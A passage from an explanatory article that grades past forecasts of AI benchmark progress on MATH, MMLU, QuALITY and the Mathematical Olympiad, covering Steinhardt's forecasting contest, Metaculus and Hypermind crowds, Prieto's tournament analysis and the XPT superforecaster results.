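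The problems were just as easy in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, so easiness alone can't explain the jump. Barnett's point about GPT-2 helps explain the rest. One of the people betting against him took it to mean that existing models could already do much more than the record showed, and argued that Barnett should therefore expect powerful AI sooner. Barnett said then that his median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence) had moved only a few years earlier. He later reported that, over two years, his median date for AI radically transforming human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

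Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline. He thought that he had not lost yet but very probably would, and that any win would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. The best MATH score was still below 90% on both dates, so both men conceded because they expected to lose.

The later results mostly bear them out, though the terms were stricter than the headline scores suggest.

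| Test condition | Outcome by the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| MATH above 90% | Score reached: the record was 94.8% before 2025 |
| MMLU above 80% in every subject | Unclear: GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, but an average can hide weak subjects |
| APPS above 80% | A later commenter counted it as met, without giving a score |
| Olympiad gold medal | The same commenter counted it as met |

The MMLU condition may be nearly impossible to meet honestly, because so many of the virology questions are faulty that a system that knew the subject perfectly could still score below 80% on them. The bet's terms also excluded results from models that had trained on the test problems, and a reader later pointed to evidence that this had happened with MATH. The commenter who counted the benchmark and mathematics conditions as met noted that the robot and Tesla conditions had not been.

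In a longer retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones one by one and found poor reasoning behind almost all of them. He had thought that guessing on MMLU scores 20%, when it scores 25%, and had not noticed that the trend would take scores past 90% within a few years. He had missed a flaw in APPS, whose checks pass some incorrect programs. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would easily have lost him the hardware condition. He still thought he had been right about the robot milestone.

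These diagnoses are unusually specific. Each concerns something he could have looked up before offering the bet, and anyone can check them against the benchmarks and trends he cites. Their lesson is to read the test and extend the trend before naming a threshold. But reading the problems would not have been enough to forecast MATH correctly. Steinhardt had helped create the benchmark and still thought the crowd's forecasts for it were high.

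## The second round of forecasts, graded in 2023

In July 2022, two weeks after reviewing the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU as of 30 June 2023, along with his reasoning. He graded both the forecasts and the reasoning in August 2023, so readers can compare his explanation of what happened with what he thought beforehand.

The forecasts in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* came from a one-hour meeting of Steinhardt's research group. The group brainstormed considerations, looked up facts, made initial forecasts, then discussed and revised them. Forecasts would be graded against the highest score that a paper or an industry laboratory reported by the deadline. Models could write out their working, but developers could not train them on the test problems. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases himself, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy" for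 someone who was also forecasting.

### The itemised forecast for MATH

Minerva had just scored 50.3%. The group listed ways to improve on it and estimated how many percentage points each might add.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among sampled solutions better than a majority vote does | 8, possibly up to 25 | The smaller Minerva found a properly reasoned correct solution within 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, 25 points above its score by vote |
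| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | Minerva had trained on only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens (word pieces) that Google collected |
| A base model trained on enough text for its size | About 4 | PaLM had trained on too little text by Chinchilla's standard |
| Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | Written reasoning had added 5 to 25 points on most other tests |
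| A larger model | About 2 | The largest Minerva beat one about a ninth of its size by 7 points |
| Cleaner web text | Small | |

Most of these numbers were guesses, but some were based on arithmetic. Steinhardt judged that training PaLM properly would help as much as making it four times bigger. Making Minerva 8.7 times bigger had added 7 points, so if each doubling adds the same amount, a fourfold increase is worth about 4.5 points, close to the 4 on his list.

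The items add up to at least 22 points, but Steinhardt didn't expect all of them to happen. He found a gain of more than 14 points easy to imagine and one of more than 21 fairly plausible. His median estimate was a gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a large organisation tried to improve the score.

He also extended the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would have taken it to 85.1%. Scores on other benchmarks had usually jumped early and then slowed, so he guessed that MATH would advance 60% as fast as before, which again gave 71%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he guessed the 60% in the same session. If he had used 75%, the figure he chose for MMLU, the trend would have given 76%.

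To estimate the chance of a year with almost no progress, he counted six language-model papers since the start of 2019 that had set broad records, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is 18%. He estimated that there were about 1.1 large mathematics projects a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year without one. If the two were independent, 6% of years would have neither. He raised this to 12% because the quiet years for each probably tend to coincide, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

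These considerations led him to a median of 71%. The Metaculus median was 74%, and he moved his own up to 73%. His final distribution had a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

### The forecast for MMLU

MMLU scores had risen more steadily, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. He estimated past progress at 1.2 points a month and expected three-quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points over the year.

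He started from 74.2% rather than Chinchilla's record of 67.5%. Minerva had scored 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9% on the 19 of 57 subjects that cover science, engineering and mathematics, so a model as good as the better of the two in every subject would score 67.5 + 20.1 × 19/57, or 74.2%. Nobody had built such a model, and he gave a 65% chance that somebody would. Extrapolating the trend from 74.2% gave 85%, and a short list of further improvements gave about 79%. After allowing for a year without a major new model, he chose a median of 82%.

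Adding a full year's trend to 74.2% arguably counts some progress twice, since past gains also came partly from combining known methods. Adding the same trend to the actual record would have given only 78%.

Hypermind's median at the time was 72.5%, below what the combination of Chinchilla and Minerva would have scored. Steinhardt wrote that the median "intuitively seems too low to me". Flan-PaLM, another Google model, passed the median that October with 75.2%.

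### What happened by June 2023

OpenAI set the records on both MMLU and MATH. GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, scored 86.4% on MMLU with five example questions in its prompt, which was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. The record on MATH rose to 69.6%, at his 41st percentile.

The MATH result came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. The team started with a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. They then had it solve practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those so that it would write one step per line. For each test problem, the model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and a majority vote among them gave the 69.6%.

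The team mainly wanted to replace the vote. They paid people to mark individual steps as right or wrong, and used about 800,000 of these marks to train a second model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the estimates gives a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give 82%, but if one is at 50%, the score drops to 42%. Picking the highest-scoring solution to each problem raised accuracy to 78.2%.

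Steinhardt did not count the 78.2%, because the marked solutions included answers to 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Counting it would have made little difference to his own grade, as 78.2% was at about his 64th percentile. But excluding it leaves out a success for his list: the new way of choosing solutions gained 8.6 points over the vote, close to the 8 he had written down.

Lightman and colleagues used most of the test problems for training, so they measured accuracy on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the score on all 5,000 problems could easily have been anywhere from the 32nd to the 52nd percentile of Steinhardt's forecast.

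### How the forecasts compared

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Result minus forecast | MMLU | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | +48.6 | 63.4% | +23.0 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 | About 82% | About +4 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| No change from July 2022 | 50.3% | +19.3 | 67.5% | +18.9 |
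| Straight line from July 2022 | 85.1% | −15.5 | 81.9% | +4.5 |

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Its forecasts were a little higher than his, and his larger error was on MMLU, where he was too low. The difference is too small to mean much, and the forecasts were not independent, because he had moved his MATH median from 71% towards the Metaculus median. His original 71% would have been closer to the result.

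Hypermind did worst overall. Its forecasters could enter predictions until 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt published his reasoning and his criticism of their median. Even so, the MMLU result fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt thought they did better than he did on MATH, because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

### Steinhardt's account of the gain on MATH

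Steinhardt then estimated where the improvement over Minerva had come from:

- 4 points from training GPT-4 on an amount of text suited to its size
- 5 points from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva
- 2 points from more training data
- 8 points from training the model on its own correct solutions
- minus 1 point from using less mathematical text than Google had

These add up to 18, which he gave as the total gain. The actual gain was 19.3.

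Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of this, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or how much mathematics was in its original training data. The 8-point estimate is based on another model, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 74% to 82% with a similar technique. Lightman and colleagues wrote that they meant the step to teach a format, not new skills. It may still have raised the score, but they did not report what the model scored without it. The breakdown also leaves out the effect of using more votes, up to 1,860 compared with Minerva's 64.

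The 8 points matter for the next forecast. If training on its own solutions did little for GPT-4, most of the 19 points came from GPT-4 being a better model to begin with. Steinhardt's list allowed only about 6 points for a larger and better-trained model. In that case, his total was nearly right because his overestimates of some items offset his underestimate of the most important one.

He named two mistakes in his reasoning. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects, as this one was in having less mathematical text. The first mistake appears in his 2022 notes, where he estimated the value of size by comparing two versions of Minerva without allowing for extra data in a future model.

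Both diagnoses are specific, but they explain very little of the error. By his own figures, one accounts for 2 points and the other for minus 1. His MATH forecast was already too high, so adding the missing data would have made it less accurate.

His other lessons concerned gains that a forecaster can't easily list. Companies may use techniques they don't report, and there are public improvements that nobody has got round to using. He had expected better reasoning prompts to help on MMLU, and such prompts existed, but OpenAI's record score did not use them. He had correctly predicted that general scaling would drive MMLU, but thought he had probably underestimated its effect. He took this as a reminder to leave room for "other" causes. A forecaster can act on that reminder, but it doesn't specify how many points to add.

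### Why Hypermind was too low again

One reader who commented on the review had taken part in the Hypermind contest. He thought its traders were less informed than other forecasters and its interface was still lacking. He also recalled that the site plotted the current record beside each question, and he guessed that this anchored ignorant forecasters downward by keeping their predictions too close to that record.

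An organiser could test whether displaying the record score anchors forecasters by showing it to half of them and hiding it from the rest. If those who didn't see it forecast higher scores, the organiser could remove the display or show the whole trend. Hypermind's forecasts alone don't settle whether anchoring occurred. Its MMLU median was only 5 points above the record, which is consistent with anchoring, but its MATH median was 14 points above. Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters knew the same records and forecast much higher scores on both benchmarks.

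The same commenter did not forecast on the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. At least some of the forecasts were therefore for a score that a few people could already have looked up.

Someone also asked in the comments whether Hypermind's 2023 figures included forecasts from 2021 that forecasters had never updated. Old forecasts can't have dominated on MATH, where the median rose from 21% in 2021 to 64.1% by July 2022, so most of the weight must have come from people who knew about Minerva. On MMLU the median rose only from 63.4% to 72.5%, and old forecasts could have kept it low. Hypermind could settle this by recomputing the median from forecasts entered after June 2022. If the MMLU median rose to about 80%, Hypermind could fix the problem by deleting old forecasts whenever the record score exceeds them.

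### How much did the method help?

Steinhardt was one researcher with two forecasts, as he acknowledged, and he had two advantages over the 2021 crowd. He knew that MATH had reached 50.3%, and he was forecasting less than a year ahead. His results are therefore limited evidence that machine-learning researchers were getting better at anticipating benchmark progress, as some commentators concluded.

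The short horizon can't explain why Steinhardt's forecast was more accurate than the crowd's worst forecast for 2022. In August 2021, the crowd forecast just over ten months ahead, to June 2022, and was 37.6 points too low on MATH. Steinhardt forecast more than eleven months ahead and was 3.4 points too high.

On MATH, knowing about Minerva helped far more than Steinhardt's list. Hypermind's error for June 2023 fell from 48.6 points in the 2021 forecast to 5.5 in July 2022, before its forecasters could read the list, and Steinhardt's own error was only 2 points smaller. On MMLU, the new information and shorter horizon cut Hypermind's error from 23.0 points to 13.9. Steinhardt did better, with an error of 4.4, but Metaculus matched him without publishing an itemised list, and a straight line through past MMLU scores would have given almost exactly his median.

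Steinhardt's MATH forecast was little different from one that assumed only that the record, then 50.3%, could not fall and that every score from there to 100% was equally likely. That simpler forecast would have had a median of 75%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 95%. Steinhardt's corresponding figures were 73%, 55% and 90%. The result would have been at the simpler forecast's 39th percentile, almost the same place as in his distribution. On MMLU, the same method would have given a median of 84%, closer to the result than his.

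This is not a good way to forecast in general, because it gives the same prediction for next month as for ten years from now. But it does show that two results near the middle of wide distributions are weak evidence of skill. Steinhardt and Metaculus did clearly avoid Hypermind's mistake of expecting MMLU to stall.

His list had a different advantage: it made the reasoning open to correction. Without it, nobody could have known that the gain from better selection was nearly right or that he had left out data growth. He also became more optimistic about expert forecasts in general. The poor ones he had in mind a year earlier came from hallway conversations, and he guessed that formal predictions with a small reward led people to take more care. (He reached this view partly from a provisional look at the XPT.)

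The same forecasters, who had been slightly too high for 2023, were too low for later years. At about the same time, Steinhardt gave a median of 80.7% for MATH in June 2024. The July 2022 medians on Metaculus were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The record was about 90% in June 2024 and at least 94.8% in June 2025, so all three forecasts missed by roughly 7 to 9 points. Those errors are modest, but scores this close to 100% left little room for larger ones. For June 2025, Metaculus expected 12 wrong answers in 100, and the best systems gave about 5 at most.

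### The last two years of the contest

The 2021 crowd's forecasts for MATH never caught up with the scores.

| Date | 2021 crowd forecast | Best score | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 |
| June 2024 | 31% | About 90% | About 59 |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8%, probably about 97% | 43 to 45 |

The June 2024 figure comes from *AI trends relative to AI predictions*, a post of a few sentences by the economist Tyler Cowen (2024). Cowen does not name the model or say whether it used tools. Even if the eligible record had stayed at 69.6%, the crowd's forecast would have been almost 39 points too low.

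Tools matter because a model that can run programs has a large advantage on this test. In August 2023, after the second deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. One reader of Steinhardt's review saw nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded this. Another, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, replied that the human test-takers had no calculators and that a comment on a related question had ruled out calculators in early 2022. He argued that many contest problems become trivial when a short program can try a thousand possible answers. Whether tools were allowed could change the grade of a forecast that was nearly right, but not of one that was 40 points too low.

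The figure of about 97% for 2025 comes from MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside. They chose the problems at random and found that the difficulty and subjects matched those of the full test, so an online comparison of the 2021 forecasts with 2025 scores is wrong to describe them as only the hardest problems. At scores this high, the sampling error is only about 1.5 points. The subset is also better than the full test for measuring newer models, because OpenAI published its marked solutions to the other 4,500 problems and developers may have trained on them.

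The MMLU record in June 2023 was 86.4%, already far above the crowd's 2021 expectations. Later records can't be lower, so the July 2022 Metaculus forecasts of 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025 could be too high by at most 1.6 and 6.6 points, respectively. About 6.5% of the questions are faulty, so 93% is also close to the highest score a system could get without matching errors in the answer key.

Progress on the two vision benchmarks, by contrast, was slower than forecast. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay from August 2024, includes a chart comparing the 2021 forecasts for 2024 with the scores to date. Progress on the language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, was far ahead of the forecasts, while progress on the vision benchmarks, video recognition and adversarial images, was somewhat behind them. This pattern fits an explanation specific to language models, but not one that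 applies to AI as a whole, such as a general habit of caution.

A reader of the essay suggested that the 2021 forecasters may have underestimated how much companies would spend, and that progress per dollar may actually have been slower than they assumed. The essay's writer had no data on this and noted that Steinhardt's first review did not mention it. The idea could be tested against the contest's questions about how much computing power organisations would use. If those forecasts were also far too low, the lesson would be to forecast spending before forecasting benchmark scores.

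Steinhardt does not appear to have addressed the question. He ended his 2023 review by looking forward to the next round of results, but the posts under his LessWrong account, jsteinhardt, include no later review of the contest. The newest post there is from March 2025.

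## Whether underprediction held across larger sets of questions

The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU became well known because they missed by so much. Forecasters wrote long accounts of those misses, but hardly anyone writes about a forecast that was off by one percentage point. Bias is a pattern across a whole set of forecasts, so a fair test has to score every question in the set, including those that drew little attention.

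### How striking misses mislead

A record score can't fall, so the largest misses on new benchmarks would mostly be underpredictions even if forecasters had no bias. Broad claims of underprediction often rest on a few such misses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its evidence includes the MATH and MMLU forecasts and a claim that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023. Hypermind did, but Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts for MATH were slightly too high that year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's work as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated benchmark progress, but his contest was open to anyone and did not compare those groups.

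Scoring predictions early also tends to overstate how often forecasters were too cautious, because a prediction that AI won't do something this year can fail on any day but can't be confirmed until 31 December. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes scoring ten predictions for the year five months early, after deciding that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed. That failure proved more ambiguous than it had seemed.

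Charles Dillon dealt with a similar problem in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), the earlier analysis that had found weak evidence of overprediction. Only seven of the 41 questions about when something would happen had resolved, and in six of those the event came earlier than the crowd expected. This does not by itself show underprediction, because most of the 41 questions concerned the distant future, so those that had already resolved were bound to be mostly early ones.

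Dillon therefore checked how many of the 41 events the crowd had expected by then. The crowd had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance. Those chances implied that about six or more events would happen, and four had.

Dillon's other questions showed no overall underprediction. On 16 questions about quantities, eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress. Only two of the 16 results fell inside the crowd's 50% intervals, compared with about eight expected from a calibrated crowd. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, the median forecasts implied 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would have seen 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dillon thought the questions were probably linked, which makes the result less surprising, so he called the evidence for overprediction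 weak.

### The Open Philanthropy questions

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 AI forecasting questions from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Open Philanthropy employee Javier Prieto analysed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. He used the "Metaculus prediction" at the time each question closed. This prediction gives more weight to forecasters with better records.

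To measure bias, Prieto found the percentile at which each result fell in the forecast distribution. He reversed the scale for questions where lower numbers mean faster progress, so a high percentile always means that forecasters underpredicted progress. If forecasters are unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Over all 69 questions, Prieto could not distinguish the percentiles from an even spread, so he found no evidence of bias.

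The pattern changed when he separated the questions by type. The averages below come from the percentiles he published for each question.

| Type of question | Questions | Average percentile of the result | Prieto's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63rd | Progress underestimated |
| Economic indicators, such as technology share prices | 10 | 37th | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |
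| Computing power and its price | 10 | 24th | Overestimated |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 23rd | Overestimated |

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions. If there had been twice as many questions about benchmarks and half as many about papers, the same forecasters might have appeared to underestimate AI.

The benchmark result is also less secure than the number of questions implies, because the 32 questions covered only 13 benchmarks and composite indices, most of them at two or three dates. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He expected that forecasters had since become more bullish, as he had. Metaculus responded by opening a question on where future benchmark results would fall, on average, in its crowd's forecast distributions.

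The misses on these benchmarks were much smaller than the one on MATH. Among tests scored out of 100, the largest underprediction was 5.3 points, on a test of labelling every part of an image. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. That result was at the 97th percentile of the forecast only because forecasters had been so sure that the record would barely move.

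When forecasters missed badly, they more often overpredicted progress than underpredicted it. Of the 69 results, twelve fell below the 5th percentile of the crowd's forecast and only three or four fell above the 95th, while good calibration would put about three and a half at each end. Three of the twelve are questionable because the result was at or near the lowest value forecasters could enter, but the other nine still outnumber the results above the 95th percentile.

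### How accurate the forecasts were

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score that compares each forecast with an even spread of probability over all allowed values. A forecast that only matches the even spread scores zero. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities. In base 2, this means forecasters typically gave values near the result about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would have. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

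Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, raised two objections in the comments. He pointed out that a perfect forecast often scores worse than an even spread. If you roll two dice, the correct probabilities for their total score better than an even spread only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. He also thought it unfair to compare these scores with the site's average, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto accepted that the timing was an important caveat.

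Forecasters did better on an earlier set of AI questions on Metaculus, from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto reports an average score of 1.766 on its 11 resolved questions about quantities, and no evidence of bias on those or on 23 yes-or-no questions. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Forecasters in the later tournament scored worse despite the prize money, which is another reason to doubt that low pay caused the misses in Steinhardt's contest. But the two tournaments had different questions, and 11 results are too few to show whether the earlier scores were better because the forecasters were.

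### Suggested causes

Prieto called his explanations speculation and saw no common cause behind the biggest surprises, but his notes on individual questions are fairly specific. The crowd expected almost no change on COCO. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record by an amount in line with the trend of earlier years. On a composite index of image classification, the crowd's early forecast was close to the eventual result, but forecasters lowered it as months passed without a new record.

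Anyone can check this explanation against the dated forecasts, and forecasters can correct the error by allowing for the usual rate of improvement even after a quiet spell. Prieto also suggested that short-range results depend on when researchers publish, since many papers appear around large conferences.

Forecasters overpredicted the number of research papers. They assumed that past exponential growth would continue and expected about 9,600 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, but only 8,066 appeared. For some benchmarks they had relied too little on the trend, so an instruction to "be more bullish on AI" would have corrected those forecasts but made the paper forecasts worse. On computing, the largest errors were about how much graphics chip performance a dollar would buy. Prieto blamed a price spike caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand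 from cryptocurrency miners.

If forecasters underpredicted because they anchored on the current record, they should have underpredicted most on questions that resolved soon after they closed. Prieto found no link between accuracy and time to resolution, but his percentiles do show a link between time to resolution and whether the benchmark forecasts were too low or too high.

| Resolution date | Benchmark questions | Time from close to resolution | Average percentile |
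|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 4 to 9 months | 77th |
| January 2022 | 10 | 11 to 12 months | 65th |
| February 2023 | 11 | 22 months | 47th |

For February 2023, the average shows no underprediction. Part of the decline comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where forecasters expected a higher record and nobody set one. Without that game, the last two averages are the 73rd and 52nd percentiles. The comparison is still imperfect because about half of the 2023 questions excluded models trained on extra data, which may have slowed progress on those questions.

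Prieto also considered a broader explanation, that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effect on the world lags. He doubted that his data could support it. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may reflect conference dates more than growth in the field.

### Metaculus's own study

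Metaculus (2023) published a larger study, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, two months before Prieto's. It was partly a reply to Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023), which described the crowd's forecasts on AI questions as close to random. Grilo based this on their average Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Mühlbacher and two colleagues at Metaculus scored forecasts on all the platform's resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 about quantities. They averaged each question's score over the whole time it was open. They used the continuous ranked probability score for questions about quantities. Lower scores are better for both types of question.

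| | Yes-or-no questions | Questions about quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50%, or an even spread) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Both sets of forecasts clearly beat the baselines. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the yes-or-no questions and found that such a crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The 0.207 score is therefore compatible with good forecasting on hard questions, but it doesn't show that the crowd was well calibrated. One commenter asked for the data because Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result.

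The study doesn't report whether forecasters tended to overpredict or underpredict progress. The Brier score can't show this, because a 30% forecast for something that happens gets the same score as a 70% forecast for something that doesn't. The Metaculus team referred readers to Dillon's analysis for the direction of error, and noted that too few questions had resolved since then to check whether his conclusions still held.

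Mühlbacher explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the quantity questions where it did worst, and that Metaculus's weighted forecast increased the overconfidence by pushing the crowd's probabilities further towards the extremes. Dillon had also found that too many results fell outside the forecast intervals.

### Milestones from a 2016 survey

An older and more varied set of questions comes from a 2016 survey, in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Patrick Levermore (2023) judged that AI could do 10 of them by February 2023, while the median forecasts implied about 9.

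He also tested whether earlier or later dates would have made the forecasts more accurate. The actual forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which worsened to 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times further away and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times closer. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, another review of the same milestones, also judged that the researchers were about right overall.

As in Prieto's analysis, the total hid errors in both directions. Levermore found faster progress than expected in text generation and coding, and slower progress in games and robotics. The researchers had given AI a 50% chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and Levermore judged that it had done so in less than seven. They had also given AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players at Angry Birds within six years, but it had not.

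Levermore's count depends on some subjective judgements, and his 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. If the true number was 15, the researchers were clearly too cautious. His count still weakens the idea that machine-learning researchers are generally too pessimistic about AI, though it doesn't show how they would have forecast MATH.

### Why MATH and MMLU were different

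Forecasters also underpredicted progress on Prieto's set of benchmarks, but their errors were far smaller than on MATH and MMLU. The type of benchmark probably explains much of the difference. His set included neither test, and several of its benchmarks had little room left for improvement. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, stayed at 90.94% from June 2021 to February 2023. In contrast, the record on MATH was 6.9%, and researchers had hardly tried to raise it.

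In Prieto's set, results on image benchmarks averaged the 73rd percentile and results on language benchmarks the 57th, so the contrast between language and vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest doesn't appear there. The contest's evidence that forecasters underestimated language models in particular therefore doesn't extend to older language tests.

The date of the forecasts explains less. The benchmark questions in Prieto's set had closed by April 2021, before Steinhardt's contest opened, so those forecasters could not have learned from its results. But all of these questions had resolved before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so we can't tell from them how the same forecasters would have done afterward.

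Metaculus's forecasts for MMLU in 2023 were much more accurate than Hypermind's, so some of the contest's error may have come from its participants. Open Philanthropy's questions also ran on Hypermind, but Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts. Scoring both platforms' forecasts on the same questions would show how much the platform mattered.

Some forecasts for 2025 reversed the pattern that Prieto found. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecasts in one survey as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth. A participant who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence made forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, and called this the opposite of the conventional wisdom.

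These surveys asked only a few questions each. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 resolved questions from the XPT in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but AI was only one of several subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that accuracy on short-range AI questions still needs to be tracked systematically, and recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead.

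## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI forecasts, graded in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Participants began forecasting just before Google announced Minerva and finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, mainly forecast the chance that AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster would kill a large part of humanity by 2100. The institute also asked about the near future, including AI benchmarks, partly to find out whether people who are good at short-range forecasts hold particular views about long-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had known outcomes.

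### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. Each team wrote a summary of its reasoning. The median participant submitted initial forecasts in July and final ones in October. The tournament had 59 questions, many of them about several dates, which is presumably why the institute gives a total of 172.

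The institute paid participants for accurate forecasts. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar says the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables show 88 superforecasters answering some questions, so the two figures are probably reversed. Most of the experts specialised in subjects other than AI, such as nuclear or biological risks. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk.

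### The probabilities given to the AI outcomes

For the benchmark questions, forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores in 2024 and 2030 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages several thousand words long. Once a result is known, these distributions show the chance each forecaster gave to a score at least that high.

The AI experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, so they gave a 50% chance to a record above 80% and a 5% chance to one above 95%. A straight line between those two points gives rough probabilities of 35% for a record above 85% and 20% for one above 90%.

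The institute reports that the experts gave the actual result a probability of 21.4%. That fits a record of just under 90%, which is about where it stood in mid-2024. By the end of the year the record had reached 94.8%, the score that settled Barnett's Metaculus question, and the experts would have given a score that high a probability of only about 6%. The institute therefore probably used a score from around the middle of the year.

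The fourth question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. Here the forecast is a distribution over years, and the probability is the chance that it would happen by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these figures for the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
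| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups expected slower progress on every question. Still, their errors were much smaller than those in Steinhardt's contest. Only the Olympiad result fell outside a 90% interval, and only for the superforecasters. The experts were nearly right on QuALITY, and their median on MATH was about 10 points too low, compared with about 59 points for the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2024.

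### The Olympiad result

Contestants at the Olympiad have two days to solve six problems and must write full proofs. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written shortly before the July 2025 contest, notes that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI then each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

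AI systems can't enter the Olympiad as contestants, so none won a medal. The institute's chart describes the question as the year in which AI will win a gold medal, but the institute accepted gold-level performance.

AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was much less surprising in 2025 than it would have been in 2022. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 IMO problems to models already on sale. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one medium-difficulty problem and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones when allowed four attempts. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treats the score of Deep Think, Google's gold-level system, as fulfilling potential that was already visible.

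XPT participants couldn't use any of this, because they made their last forecasts in October 2022. Forecasts made outside the tournament at that time also put progress far too late. Even Lifland's revised median date for Olympiad gold, 2033, was eight years too late.

### How the MATH forecasts changed during the tournament

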